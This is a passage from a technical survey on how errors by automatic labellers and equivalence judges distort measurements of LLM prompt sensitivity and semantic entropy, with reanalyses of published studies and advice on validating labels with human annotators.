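| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |

An equivalence judge that compares every answer with every other has even more chances to make a mistake. Nine answers make 36 pairs. If all nine mean the same thing and the judge has an independent 2% chance of marking each pair as different, it will report at least one disagreement 52% of the time.

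Other summaries of the same nine labels are much less sensitive to labelling errors. The average share of pairs with different labels would be about 4%, however many answers there were. The label on the original phrasing would differ from the majority label on about 2% of questions. The "any" measure rarely misses a real disagreement. But if 5% of questions had a real disagreement and the labeller had a 2% error rate, the measure would flag about 21% of questions, and three-quarters of those flags would be false.

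These figures assume independent errors, which is close to the worst case. With nine answers and an average error rate of 2%, the chance of at least one error is at most 9 × 2% = 18%, whether or not the errors are independent. It would reach 18% if no set of nine answers ever contained more than one error, for instance if the labeller made all its errors on a single phrasing.

For the same average error rate, fewer questions show false disagreements when the errors cluster. Suppose that the labeller gets 20% of answers wrong on the hard questions, which are one in ten, and none wrong on the others. The average is still 2%, but only about 9% of questions show false disagreements. If the labeller always misread either all nine answers to a question or none of them, there would be no false disagreements. This can happen when the model repeats the same short answer nine times. The labels would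 then be consistent but wrong, which would not affect this measure but would distort a comparison of shares.

### Cluster counts and entropy

Entropy measures how widely answers spread over meanings. If p_i is the share of answers in cluster i, the entropy is

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

With natural logarithms, the entropy H is 0 when all answers have the same meaning and 0.69 when two meanings are equally common. A false split adds a cluster and raises the entropy, while a false merge removes one and lowers it. The next table shows the effect of a few errors in judging ten answers.

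| True clusters | True entropy | Error | Clusters found | Measured entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | One answer split off | 9, 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | Two answers split off separately | 8, 1, 1 | 0.64 |
| 7, 3 | 0.61 | One "yes" split off | 6, 1, 3 | 0.90 |
| 7, 3 | 0.61 | One "not yes" joins the "yes" cluster | 8, 2 | 0.50 |
| 7, 3 | 0.61 | The two clusters merge | 10 | 0 |

Two stray answers are enough to make a fully consistent set look as varied as one with seven yeses and three noes.

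How a researcher builds clusters determines which error does more damage. The seven "yes" answers form 21 pairs among themselves and another 21 with the three other answers. If a chain of matches is enough to join two clusters, one false merge among the second 21 pairs erases the difference between the clusters. With f = 0.05 and independent errors, this happens 66% of the time. If every pair in a cluster must match, one false split among the first 21 pairs breaks up the "yes" cluster, which also happens 66% of the time when s = 0.95.

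Collecting more answers can make the judge overstate entropy even more. Suppose that all answers have the same meaning, but the judge puts 5% of them in separate clusters, one per answer. The measured entropy is 0.28 with 100 answers and 0.51 with 10,000, because each additional misjudged answer adds another cluster.

Measured error rates are large enough to matter. *Functional Entropy* (2026) applies the method to computer code, where running the programs shows which ones behave alike. For Python, the judge misplaced 10.3 to 17.9% of responses by splitting programs that had given identical output on a set of tests. These figures are upper limits, since programs that match on these tests can still differ on other inputs. *Functional Entropy* calls the error conservative because it inflates the uncertainty estimate. That is reasonable for a system that warns users about unreliable code, but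 in a consistency test the same error makes the model look more inconsistent than it is.

For short factual questions, *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites audits that found a clustering accuracy of about 94%. Most of the errors were wordy refusals that should have been clustered together but were split apart. If one phrasing of a question gets more refusals than the other, these errors will raise that phrasing's entropy more.

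Small samples bias entropy in the opposite direction. With ten answers, a common number in this field, rare meanings often do not appear, so the entropy of the observed shares is too low on average. For true shares of 0.70 and 0.30, it averages 0.56, while the true entropy is 0.61. An estimate affected by both this bias and false splits may be about right by chance.

Correcting only the first bias can therefore make the estimate worse. One correction that McCabe and colleagues discuss treats singletons, clusters with only one answer, as a sign of unseen meanings. It multiplies the number of clusters by n/(n − singletons), where n is the number of answers. If ten answers share one meaning but the judge puts two of them in separate clusters of their own, there are three clusters, and the correction raises the estimate to 3.75 meanings. The estimator that McCabe and colleagues propose takes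 the larger of this figure and one based on entailment probabilities, so it would be at least 3.75.

Their tests can't show how much this matters. On biomedical questions, their corrected entropy reduced the mean squared error for one Gemma model from 1.79 to 0.69. But the benchmark was an entropy calculated from 100 automatically clustered answers, so false splits would have raised the benchmark too.

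Even perfectly measured entropy is a poor test of whether two phrasings get the same answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question "yes" 70% of the time under one phrasing and 30% under the other, the entropy is the same for both. Comparing entropies shows only whether one phrasing makes the model's answers more varied.

### Estimating entropy without clusters

A researcher who knows the judge's error rates can skip clustering and work directly from the pairwise verdicts. Two papers from October 2026 derive minimax rates for this approach, meaning the smallest worst-case error that any estimator can guarantee and how fast that error falls as the number of answers grows.

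In *Rarity Determines Minimax Rates of Semantic Entropy from Weak Pairwise Judgments*, Yu and Liu (2026) assume that each of n answers has one of at most K hidden meanings, drawn independently from an unknown distribution. A judge compares every pair of answers and declares a match with probability s if their meanings are the same and f if they differ. Both probabilities are known, and the verdicts are independent given the meanings.

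The simplest quantity to estimate is the collision probability, the chance that two answers share a meaning. This is the true agreement rate, so rearranging the earlier formula recovers it:

collision probability = (observed agreement − f) / (s − f)

With two meanings, the entropy can be calculated from the collision probability. For example, a collision probability of 0.58 means that the shares must be 0.70 and 0.30. With three meanings, the same collision probability can correspond to different entropies. Shares of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 and shares of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 both have a collision probability of 0.5, but their entropies are 0.69 and 0.87.

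To tell these apart, the researcher also needs the probability that three answers share a meaning. For each pair, the researcher subtracts f from the verdict (1 for a match, 0 otherwise) and divides by s − f. The result averages 1 for same-meaning pairs and 0 for others. The product of the results for answers 1 and 2 and for answers 2 and 3 averages 1 if all three share a meaning and 0 otherwise. With K possible meanings, the researcher needs such products for groups of up to K answers.

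Each product for K answers uses K − 1 noisy verdicts, and dividing by a small s − f magnifies the noise in each. Against this, there are roughly n^K groups to average over. For a weak judge, these two effects combine into an effective sample size:

N = n^K × (s − f)^(2K−2)

### Why rare meanings slow learning

Yu and Liu found that the difficulty depends on how many of the meanings may be rare. If none are, the mean squared error of the best estimator falls in proportion to 1/N. One rare meaning adds only a logarithmic factor. If two or more may be rare, the error falls much more slowly, in proportion to 1/N^(1/r), where r is the number of meanings that may be rare. With five possible meanings, reducing the squared error to a hundredth takes about 2.5 times as many answers if no meaning is rare, but about 40 times as many if four may be.

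This is because entropy is much more sensitive to rare meanings than collision probability is. Compare shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 with shares of 0.98, 0.02 and 0. The entropies differ by 0.014 and the collision probabilities by only 0.0002. If the rare shares are ten times smaller, the difference in entropy shrinks by a factor of ten, but the difference in collision probability shrinks by a factor of a hundred. The verdicts then barely reflect the difference between the two distributions, although it still affects the entropy.

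No estimator is reliable if the judge is too weak for the number of answers. Suppose the judge weakens as the number of answers n grows, with s − f shrinking like n^(−γ). An estimator whose worst-case error tends to zero exists only if γ is below K/(2K − 2), where K is the number of meanings. This threshold is 3/4 for three meanings, 2/3 for four and 5/8 for five, and it approaches 1/2 as K grows. Equivalently, n must grow faster than (s − f)^(−(2K−2)/K). For s − f = 0.01, that expression is about 460 with three meanings and 1,600 with five, but the theory doesn't give the constants needed to convert these into sample sizes.

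Above γ = 1/2, with at most three meanings, the verdicts no longer help to identify what an individual answer means. Guessing the most common meaning works about as well, even for someone who knows the meanings of all the other answers. The entropy can still be estimated up to the threshold, because averages over many answers contain information that no single answer does. The agreement rate can be estimated with an even worse judge, because by Yu and Liu's variance bound, n only has to grow faster than 1/(s − f). Agreement is therefore safer to report than entropy when the judge is poor.

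### Errors that depend on the pair of meanings

Real judges confuse some pairs of meanings more than others. For example, they are more likely to merge "yes" with "yes, with conditions" than with "no". *Pair-Dependent Judge Errors Change the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) allows a different match probability for every pair of meanings, again assuming that the researcher knows all these probabilities.

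In the running example, unequal match probabilities make it harder to recover the true entropy from the observed agreement. The labeller gives two "yes" answers the same label 82% of the time and two "not yes" answers the same label 90.5% of the time. If the true share of "yes" is 0.70, the observed agreement is 0.542. A true share of 0.36 gives the same observed agreement but a different entropy (0.65 instead of 0.61). If the match probabilities were equal for both meanings, the only other share with the same agreement as 0.70 would be 0.30, which also has the same entropy, so the ambiguity would not affect the entropy estimate.

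The same kind of ambiguity arises with three meanings. For a typical judge, there is a mix of meanings at which every answer has the same expected number of matches, whatever its meaning. Near that mix, two distributions on opposite sides of it can have different entropies but produce the same statistics for pairs and trios of answers. Distinguishing them requires patterns among four answers, which are noisier. The table shows the consequences, where Δ is the scale of the differences between the judge's match probabilities (s − f in the simplest case).

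| Judge, with three meanings | Squared error falls like | Threshold for γ |
|---|---|---|
| Same error rates for every pair | (n³Δ⁴)^(−1/2) | 3/4 |
| s depends on the meaning, f is constant | (n⁵Δ⁸)^(−1/5) | 5/8 |
| Every pair has its own rate, favourable case | (n⁴Δ⁶)^(−1/3) | 2/3 |
| Every pair has its own rate, unfavourable case | (n⁴Δ⁶)^(−1/3), plus a term that vanishes only as n⁵Δ⁸ grows | 5/8 |

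In the unfavourable case, two quite different distributions give identical statistics for all the tree-shaped patterns of up to four answers that the estimator uses. For one judge that Liu and colleagues analyse in detail, one distribution has shares of about 0.01, 0.71 and 0.27, and the other has shares of 0.16, 0.01 and 0.83. Their entropies are 0.65 and 0.48. Distinguishing them requires patterns among five answers, which is why the threshold is lower. Of 168 randomly generated judges that met the paper's conditions, 125 had at least one such pair.

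### How far the results apply

Both papers concern judges that are almost uninformative. The rates hold when n(s − f)² is close to zero. With 800 answers, s − f would have to be well below 0.035. A judge that matches 50% of same-meaning pairs and 49% of other pairs, for example, has an s − f of 0.01. GPT-5.4's was 0.84 in the test described earlier. With a judge that good, the number of answers limits the accuracy of Yu and Liu's estimator more than random noise in the verdicts does. The thresholds therefore don't imply that entropy is impossible to estimate with today's judges.

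Researchers also need to know the error rates accurately, particularly when the judge is weak. If s − f is 0.01, misjudging f by 0.01 shifts the corrected agreement rate by 1, its full range. If s − f is 0.84, the same mistake shifts it by about 0.01. Yu and Liu report that, for up to three meanings, calibrating the judge on pairs with known meanings doesn't slow the rate. Liu and colleagues didn't analyse how a mistake in the assumed probabilities would affect their estimator.

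The least realistic assumption is that the judge's errors are independent. A judge that misreads an oddly worded answer may misread it in all 799 of its comparisons, and it will repeat the error for every copy of that answer. The 319,600 verdicts on 800 answers then contain much less information than they would if the errors were independent. Averaging can't fully correct this, because the estimators multiply verdicts that share an answer, and correlated errors bias those products. Liu and colleagues haven't established either the upper or the lower bound for judges like this.

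## How much reported prompt sensitivity comes from the scoring method

If labelling errors can make a consistent model look inconsistent, they may account for part of the prompt sensitivity that some studies report. Hua and colleagues checked this by scoring the same seven models in two ways, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They concluded that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of scoring.

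Hua and colleagues' templates leave the test question unchanged and vary the text around it. For multiple-choice questions, they vary the instructions, the option labels (letters or numbers) and the requested answer format. For questions about stories, one template imitates a game show and another asks the model to whisper its reply. All the models used deterministic decoding. Hua and colleagues compared established scoring rules, which they call heuristic, with a model grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which compared each response with a reference answer.

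The biggest change was for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With heuristic scoring, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the grader, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also print a range of 0.17 for the grader, but 12 values with that standard deviation can't span more than about 0.025, so it is probably a misprint.)

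They also ranked the models under each template and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The table compares the same models under both scoring methods.

| Benchmark | Models | Heuristic scoring | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA (school science) | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
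| NarrativeQA (stories) | 4 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

On GPQA Diamond, the ranking of four small open models depended heavily on the template even with the grader. Adding three commercial models raised the correlation to 0.90, probably because they are so far ahead of the open models that they seldom swap ranks with them.

On MATH, the heuristic was a good parser that extracted the boxed answer and checked whether it was algebraically equal to the reference. It gave almost the same results as the model grader, so a model grader isn't always necessary. But this was a mild test, since some of the MATH templates had identical wording and differed only in their worked examples.

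The choice of grader mattered little on ARC-Challenge, except for Gemini 2.0 Flash. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.020 when it graded its own answers and 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded them.

### Log-likelihood scoring and extraction errors

For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the heuristic was log-likelihood scoring, which picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, without having it write an answer. The grader scored written answers. The comparison therefore changed both the scoring method and the output being scored, so the fall from 0.28 to 0.005 doesn't measure extraction error.

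Gemma-2's results suggest that log-likelihood scoring failed on a few templates. Guessing on four-option questions would give an accuracy of 0.25, and three templates at 0.25 with nine at 0.90 would produce a standard deviation of about 0.28. Some templates asked for a reply such as "I have chosen option [choice]". The natural first word of that reply is "I", so the probabilities of the option letters at that point may mean very little.

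Molfese and colleagues test the effect of extraction more directly because they applied their regexes and xFinder to the same written answers. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models, in per cent. MMLU-Redux is a corrected set of exam questions.

| Questions | Labeller | No format instruction | Reason first | Fixed format | Worked examples | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Redux, all | Regex | 57.8 | 57.6 | 57.7 | 60.3 | 2.7 |
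| | xFinder | 59.7 | 60.3 | 58.0 | 60.7 | 2.7 |
| MMLU-Redux, science and maths | Regex | 44.0 | 44.5 | 43.2 | 44.5 | 1.3 |
| | xFinder | 46.1 | 47.2 | 43.6 | 45.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Redux, humanities | Regex | 53.0 | 52.7 | 54.8 | 56.7 | 4.0 |
| | xFinder | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 56.8 | 1.8 |
| OpenbookQA | Regex | 69.0 | 71.0 | 71.1 | 74.6 | 5.6 |
| | xFinder | 71.1 | 72.6 | 71.2 | 74.6 | 3.5 |

Replacing the regexes with xFinder, a better extractor, more than halved the apparent effect of the prompt on humanities questions but nearly tripled it on science and maths questions. In science and maths, the regexes found no answer in 11.3% of responses when the models reasoned first, compared with 0.8% when they used a fixed format. These failures hid most of the benefit of reasoning. The prompts differ much more than two phrasings of a question would, and xFinder also makes mistakes, so the exact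 ranges matter less than the finding that better extraction can shrink or widen them.

NarrativeQA is the closest of Hua and colleagues' benchmarks to a free-text consistency test. Its heuristic scoring measures word overlap, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference answer is "50 years". Some of the prompt sensitivity reported on it was surely a scoring artifact. But the grader also agreed least with human annotators on NarrativeQA, with a kappa of 0.67, compared with at least 0.86 on the other benchmarks. The annotators agreed with each other only slightly more, with a kappa of 0.69.

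### Changed answers behind a stable average

Average accuracy stays the same if equal numbers of questions go from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Hua and colleagues had three annotators mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, using Gemma-2's answers for the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1-mini's for the rest. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions and varied for the other 27%.

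Labelling error could in principle explain the other 27%. If the final labels had independent errors on 2.6% of answers, a perfectly consistent model would appear to change on 27% of questions. But each final label was the majority vote of three people, which removes most individual mistakes. The last column of the next table gives a rough upper limit on the false changes these mistakes could cause. This limit is based on an error rate estimated from the agreement between annotators, and assumes that errors are independent and equally likely on every answer.

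| Benchmark | Questions whose correctness changed | Agreement between annotators (kappa) | Most that independent slips could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 14% | 0.99 | under 0.1% |
| OpenbookQA | 20% | 0.99 | under 0.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | 48% | 0.91 | 2% |
| NarrativeQA | 34% | 0.69 | 22% |
| MATH | 32% | 0.89 | 3% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 12% | 0.78 | 11% |
| All six | 27% | 0.90 | 6% |

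Independent mistakes by the annotators could therefore account for less than a quarter of the changes overall, though possibly for most of those on NarrativeQA and SimpleQA. Mistakes that the annotators shared could account for further changes. They were told to mark ambiguous answers as wrong, so a template that made the model hedge could change the label even if the model still favoured the right answer. This probably matters little on ARC-Challenge, where the annotators mostly had to match an option.

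The ARC-Challenge row is for Gemma-2, the same model whose accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.005. Its answers to 7 of the 50 questions changed between right and wrong. This measure counts a question if even one template differs, so it is much higher than the flip rate between two templates, which is about 4% according to the agreement statistics. If 40 out of 1,000 questions flip between any two templates, in random directions, the standard deviation of the accuracy will be about 0.0045. The observed 0.005 is therefore close to what we would expect from a model that changes its correctness on 4% of questions. This 4% does not include changes from one wrong answer to another.

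### Conflicting labels across paraphrases

Faghih and colleagues reworded the questions themselves. Like Hua and colleagues, they found fairly stable averages, but they reached the opposite conclusion because they looked at individual questions. The mismatch rate, which is how often the label for the original wording differed from the majority label, ranged from 1.8% to 23.3% depending on the model and benchmark. Between 4.2% and 47.6% of paraphrase sets contained at least two different labels.

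On SimpleQA, Faghih and colleagues found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 14% of questions correctly under some wordings but not others. Hua and colleagues found a similar rate, 12%, for the same model using human labels. This suggests that automatic labelling didn't create most of the changes in correctness, though the match could be partly luck, because humans labelled only 50 questions and the studies used different kinds of rewording.

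The fixed grading instructions and the panel of four graders remove some labelling errors, but the error rate can still differ between phrasings. Some paraphrases were written to sound casual, polite or supportive, and a model that copies the tone may write answers that are harder to grade. Humans checked the paraphrases but not the answer labels, so the error rates are unknown. The graders (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B) are also fairly weak, and all four were among the models under test.

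It is also unclear how the agreement rule treated answers on which the graders disagreed. Faghih and colleagues sampled 511 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, but the results for the 13 models cover only 343 to 419 of them. With reasoning switched on, one model's results cover 226. Disagreement between graders probably explains many of the missing questions. Excluding questions for this reason removes labelling errors, but it also removes hedged answers, which may be the ones that prompt wording affects most.

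The two highest rates come from the smallest model, Qwen-3 0.6B, on maths problems. A parser normalised and compared the numbers in those answers, so the panel had no role. The next table applies the amplification formula from the previous section to show how much labelling error these rates could contain. It assumes that each question has nine answers, which is about right for GSM8K, and that errors are independent and never hide a real conflict.

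| Model and benchmark | Sets with conflicting labels | Error rate that would explain them all | Real conflicts if 2% of labels are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 0.5% | not possible |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 29.7% | 3.8% | 16% |
| Qwen-3 0.6B, GSM8K | 47.6% | 6.9% | 37% |

The labels in the first row must have been very accurate, because a 2% error rate alone would have produced conflicts in 17% of sets. That model declined to answer 96% of the questions, and such refusals are presumably easy to label. Labels in the other rows may be less accurate. An error rate of 3.8% is plausible for free-text answers, so GPT-4.1's figure could reflect mostly real inconsistency or mostly labeling error.

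The largest rate, 47.6%, is harder to explain away, but it is uncertain because it doesn't match a separate table. There, Faghih and colleagues report conflicts in 64% of sets where Qwen-3 0.6B first answered correctly and 66% of those where it didn't. An overall rate would have to fall between these two figures, so the true maximum may be higher than 47.6%.

Mismatch rates are better evidence of prompt sensitivity, because a 2% error rate adds only about two percentage points to them. Parser errors alone could explain Qwen-3 0.6B's 17.7% mismatch rate on GSM8K only if the parser misread nearly one in five answers to the original wording. Some parsers do fail that often on small models, but that would be an unusually high error rate for short numerical answers.

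Graders labelled SimpleQA answers "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted", which affects how to interpret the conflicts. Qwen-3 1.7B had conflicting labels on 47% of questions, but it answered at least one wording correctly on only 2.4% of all questions. At least 44 of those 47 points were therefore conflicts between "incorrect" and "not attempted". These conflicts concern whether the model was willing to guess, and graders may well struggle to label an answer like "I'm not sure, possibly 1987".

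Like labelling errors, faulty paraphrases add up across a set. Human annotators disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of GSM8K pairs. If all of these were rewordings that changed the question, and they were spread at random, about half of the sets would contain at least one. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each paraphrase, the mismatch rate fell from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1, but it didn't fall for GPT-3.5 or Qwen-3 0.6B. Bad paraphrases therefore can't explain the weaker models' inconsistency, but they may explain a third to a half of the small amount that the stronger models showed on this benchmark.

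### Evidence from other scoring comparisons

Changing the scoring method can flip many answers between right and wrong while barely changing average accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) rescored a small model's answers to easy science questions, using a method designed to remove any advantage an option gets from its wording. In Spanish, 126 answers went from wrong to right and 124 from right to wrong, a net gain of two correct answers.

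*When Does Selection Replace Extraction?* (2026) compares two memory systems for AI agents. On 142 questions, a model grader marked only one system's answer right. One of the researchers regraded 141 of these without knowing which system had produced which answer, and found that both answers were right on 17 and both wrong on 18, so about a quarter of the differences disappeared. The model grader also graded short answers more leniently than lists, which favoured one system. If two phrasings of a prompt draw answers in different styles, a grader could favour one phrasing in the same way.

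Switching to a model grader can also make measurements less stable. In *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), a grader scored the same 50 responses 20 times at temperature 0, and the measured accuracy varied from 0.30 to 0.38. The grader also counted refusals as successes. Refusals made up 11% to 65% of the responses it marked correct, depending on the method tested, and correcting for this reversed the ranking of the methods on one benchmark. The study went back to deterministic scoring, the opposite of what Hua and colleagues recommend.

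Parsers can fail far more severely, and on a single phrasing. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) asked Mistral-7B-Instruct to state its confidence as a decimal. On a sentiment task, the parser could read 94% to 99% of the replies under three versions of the prompt, but only 0.2% under a simple paraphrase. Counting the unreadable replies as wrong would make the model look extremely sensitive to wording. The study excludes any condition in which the parser can read 80% of replies or fewer. Such failures aren't typical of multiple-choice tests, though. *ABCD* (2026) reports that its main rules extracted an answer from about 98% of outputs for most models, which leaves little room for missing answers to change an average.

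The choice of extraction rule can matter more for models that reason at length. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) applied several extraction rules to the same outputs and got different distributions of answers. In one example, a rule took an answer from the middle of the model's reasoning and missed the final one.

Some scoring choices probably hide inconsistency. *PSF-Med* (2026), which tests models that interpret medical images, counts a flip when any paraphrase changes the answer between yes and no. It excludes the 3.2% to 8.7% of responses that its keyword rules couldn't classify, mostly hedges, refusals and off-topic replies. If one wording gets "yes" and another gets "cannot determine", the flip rate doesn't include that change, even though a doctor would notice it.

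Most of the evidence on paraphrasing comes from old or small models. Hua and colleagues' four open models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and date from 2024. Their commercial models are GPT-4o-mini (July 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025) and GPT-4.1-mini (April 2025). Faghih and colleagues' 13 models range from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen-3 family, also from 2025. Newer models may be more consistent, but Faghih and colleagues' results with reasoning suggest that this will depend on the task. With reasoning switched on, Qwen-3 32B's mismatch rate fell from 6.2% to 2.1% on competition maths but rose from 15.0% to 20.5% on SimpleQA.

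## Measuring error rates with human-labelled answers

A seven-point gap between two phrasings could come from the model or from the labeller, and the researcher can't tell which from the labels alone. People have to read and label some of the answers too. The answers that both a person and the labeller have labelled form the *validation sample*, which the researcher uses to estimate the labeller's sensitivity and specificity under each phrasing.

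### What an overall score hides

Researchers often validate a labeller with a single figure, such as overall accuracy. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* shows that such a figure is of little use for judging a comparison between conditions. Six models answered questions about invented cities, films and scientists under six prompt conditions, some of which insisted that the invented thing was real. An automatic scorer labelled whether each reply made an unsupported claim. On a balanced sample of 288 replies, it agreed with the reference labels 92% of the time, but its false-positive rate (one minus specificity) was 2.6% under one condition and 33.3% under another.

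The study then compared the two sets of labels on 300 matched cases. Under the scorer's labels, the rate of unsupported claims was 9.3 percentage points higher with a prompt expressing confidence in the model's knowledge than with a neutral prompt. Under the reference labels, the difference was 2.3 points, which chance could explain. The reference labels came from a language model, not a person, but labels from a second language model also gave a difference of 2.3 points.

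Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, doesn't solve the problem because, as Collot and colleagues point out, it falls when one category is rare, even if the labeller is no worse. The labeller in the running example, which has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, has a kappa of 0.81 when 70% of answers mean "yes" and 0.45 when 95% do.

A model can also agree with humans on most items yet misjudge most of the cases that matter. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested language models as checkers of BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs about grammar in which 5.5% of the pairs were faulty. The checkers agreed with the human majority on about 94 to 95% of pairs but found only 9 to 20% of the faulty ones. A single human judge found 47%. In *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026), a person agreed with a model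 grader on 85% of 300 texts. But an annotator who reviewed every text the grader had marked as revealing a diagnosis through symptoms alone found that 82% of those labels on model outputs were wrong.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest design is a random sample of the answers to each phrasing. If one label is rare, or the researcher suspects that most of the errors are in answers with that label, it makes sense to read more of those answers. The estimates then need weights to correct for the oversampling.

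In the running example, the labeller marks 258 of the 400 answers to phrasing A as "yes" and 142 as "not yes". Suppose that annotators read all 142 of the "not yes" answers but only a third of the others:

| Label | Answers | Read by annotators | Of those read, mean "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 258 | 86 | 84 |
| "Not yes" | 142 | 142 | 28 |

Without weights, the estimated sensitivity is 84/112, or 0.75. But each of the 86 answers represents three answers, so the correct estimate is 252/280, or 0.90. Weighting can correct the estimate only if every answer had some chance of being selected, including those that the labeller couldn't parse.

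A sample of difficult answers is useful for finding out how a labeller fails, but not for estimating how often it does. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* also checked 550 replies chosen mostly for difficulty. The scorer's F1, a common measure of accuracy on the positive category, was 0.67 on those replies and 0.92 on the balanced sample.

### Labelling by hand

Annotators shouldn't see the automatic label. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that people shown a model's suggestions adopted many of them. Evaluating models against the resulting labels raised F1 on some categories by as much as 0.56.

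Showing annotators the automatic label after they have recorded their own judgement can help catch slips. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what texts reveal about their writers, does this and reports that the model sometimes found examples the annotators had missed. But rereading only the disagreements can inflate agreement, because it can bring human labels into line with the judge but can't uncover a mistake that both made. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) had people label 138 responses blind, then re-examined every response on which they and the judge differed. The final agreement was 94%, which is probably too high. Rereading a random sample of the agreements as well would show by how much.

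Annotators shouldn't know which phrasing produced an answer either, since someone who expects phrasing B to produce weaker answers may read hedged answers to it as refusals. The researcher can shuffle the answers and show the same version of the question with each one, except when a phrasing reverses what "yes" means, as "a waste of time" does in the earlier example.

Before labelling starts, the researcher needs written rules for what counts as the same meaning. For the touch-typing question, "yes" allows an ordinary condition, but it is unclear whether "Yes, if you want to be a court reporter" qualifies. A small pilot will reveal such cases so that the rules can cover them. Labellers can still interpret the same rules differently. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026), a person and a model grader applied the same decision procedure to 521 parts of bibliography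 entries and disagreed on 102. In 44 of those cases, the person saw a partial match and the model gave a harsher label. One cause was that the person treated a preprint and the published paper as versions of one work.

### Mistakes and disagreements among annotators

Human errors distort the estimated error rates, sometimes badly. Suppose that annotators mislabel 5% of answers at random, independently of the labeller's mistakes. The labeller's true rates are the same for both phrasings, but 70% of the answers to A and 90% of the answers to B mean "yes":

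| | True rate | Estimate under A | Estimate under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.68 |

Under B, nearly a third of the answers that annotators label "not yes" actually mean "yes". The labeller gets most of these right, but the researcher counts them as errors because they disagree with the annotators. A real difference in the model's answers can therefore make the labeller's error rates look very different when they are equal.

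If annotators and the labeller misread the same answers, the bias goes the other way. Suppose annotators misread 5% of the "yes" answers to A, and the labeller misreads all of those too. The labeller's sensitivity then appears to be 0.95 instead of 0.90.

Having two annotators label every answer and a third settle their disagreements removes most independent errors. If each of the three mislabels 5% of answers, the first two disagree on about 9.5%, and only about 0.7% of the final labels are wrong. The gain is smaller if the annotators tend to mislabel the same answers.

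Careful people disagree about some answers because the category is vague. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) classified whether models gave up a position under attack. On 30 responses that two people labelled, the kappa between them was 0.395, no higher than the kappa between either person and the model judge (0.405 and 0.469). This sample is small, but most of the disagreement in the larger sample concerned responses that partly gave up the position, which suggests an unclear category boundary more than a poor judge.

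Sensitivity has no clear meaning for an answer without a true category. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) assumes that people agree or have a procedure for settling disagreements. It notes that otherwise the target may have to be the distribution of human judgements. A simpler option is to estimate the error rates twice, once under a strict reading of the category and once under a lenient one. The researcher should also report how many unresolved answers each phrasing produced. If phrasing B produces three times as many as phrasing A, the phrasing has affected the model's answers, even if nobody can say whether those answers mean "yes".

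### Sampling pairs for an equivalence judge

The validation sample for an equivalence judge needs to include pairs of answers from within phrasing A, within phrasing B and between the two, because the judge's error rates may differ among these groups. Leaving out a group means assuming that its error rates match those of the others.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* had to assume that its judge's error rates carry over to pairs of human comments, which it describes as plausible but untested. Each of its 164 human-labelled pairs contained an AI reviewer's comment and a comment by either another AI reviewer or a person. The judge marked 6.0% of pairs from different human reviewers as similar, and correcting for its error rates reduced this to 3.4%. The correction uses a false merge rate of 3.2%, based on three errors in 94 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere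 from 1% to 9%. At 6%, every match between human reviewers could be a false merge. The study's interval for the corrected figure, 0 to 7.7%, reflects that uncertainty but still depends on the assumption that the error rates carry over.

Detecting small differences between groups of pairs takes many labelled pairs. In the earlier example with long and short answers, the judge matched 90% of same-meaning pairs within phrasings and 86.8% of same-meaning pairs between phrasings, which created a false agreement gap of nearly 0.02. Detecting that difference in match rates with 80% power takes about 1,570 same-meaning pairs of each kind, which requires labelling roughly 2,700 random pairs of each kind.

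If the answers fall into a few categories, people can categorise single answers much more quickly than they can compare pairs. Categorising 100 answers gives the correct verdict for all 4,950 pairs among them. These pairs are not independent, because one oddly worded answer can cause errors in 99 of them, so the margin of error must be calculated by resampling answers rather than pairs. Pairs of identical answers need no human label, but the researcher should count them separately from pairs with different wording.

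### How many answers to label

In the running example, sensitivity fell from 0.90 under A to 0.80 under B, which produced the false gap of seven points. The next table shows how many answers people must label to detect such a fall with 80% power at the 5% level, if 70% of answers mean "yes".

| Sensitivity under A and B | False gap | True "yes" answers per phrasing | Random answers per phrasing |
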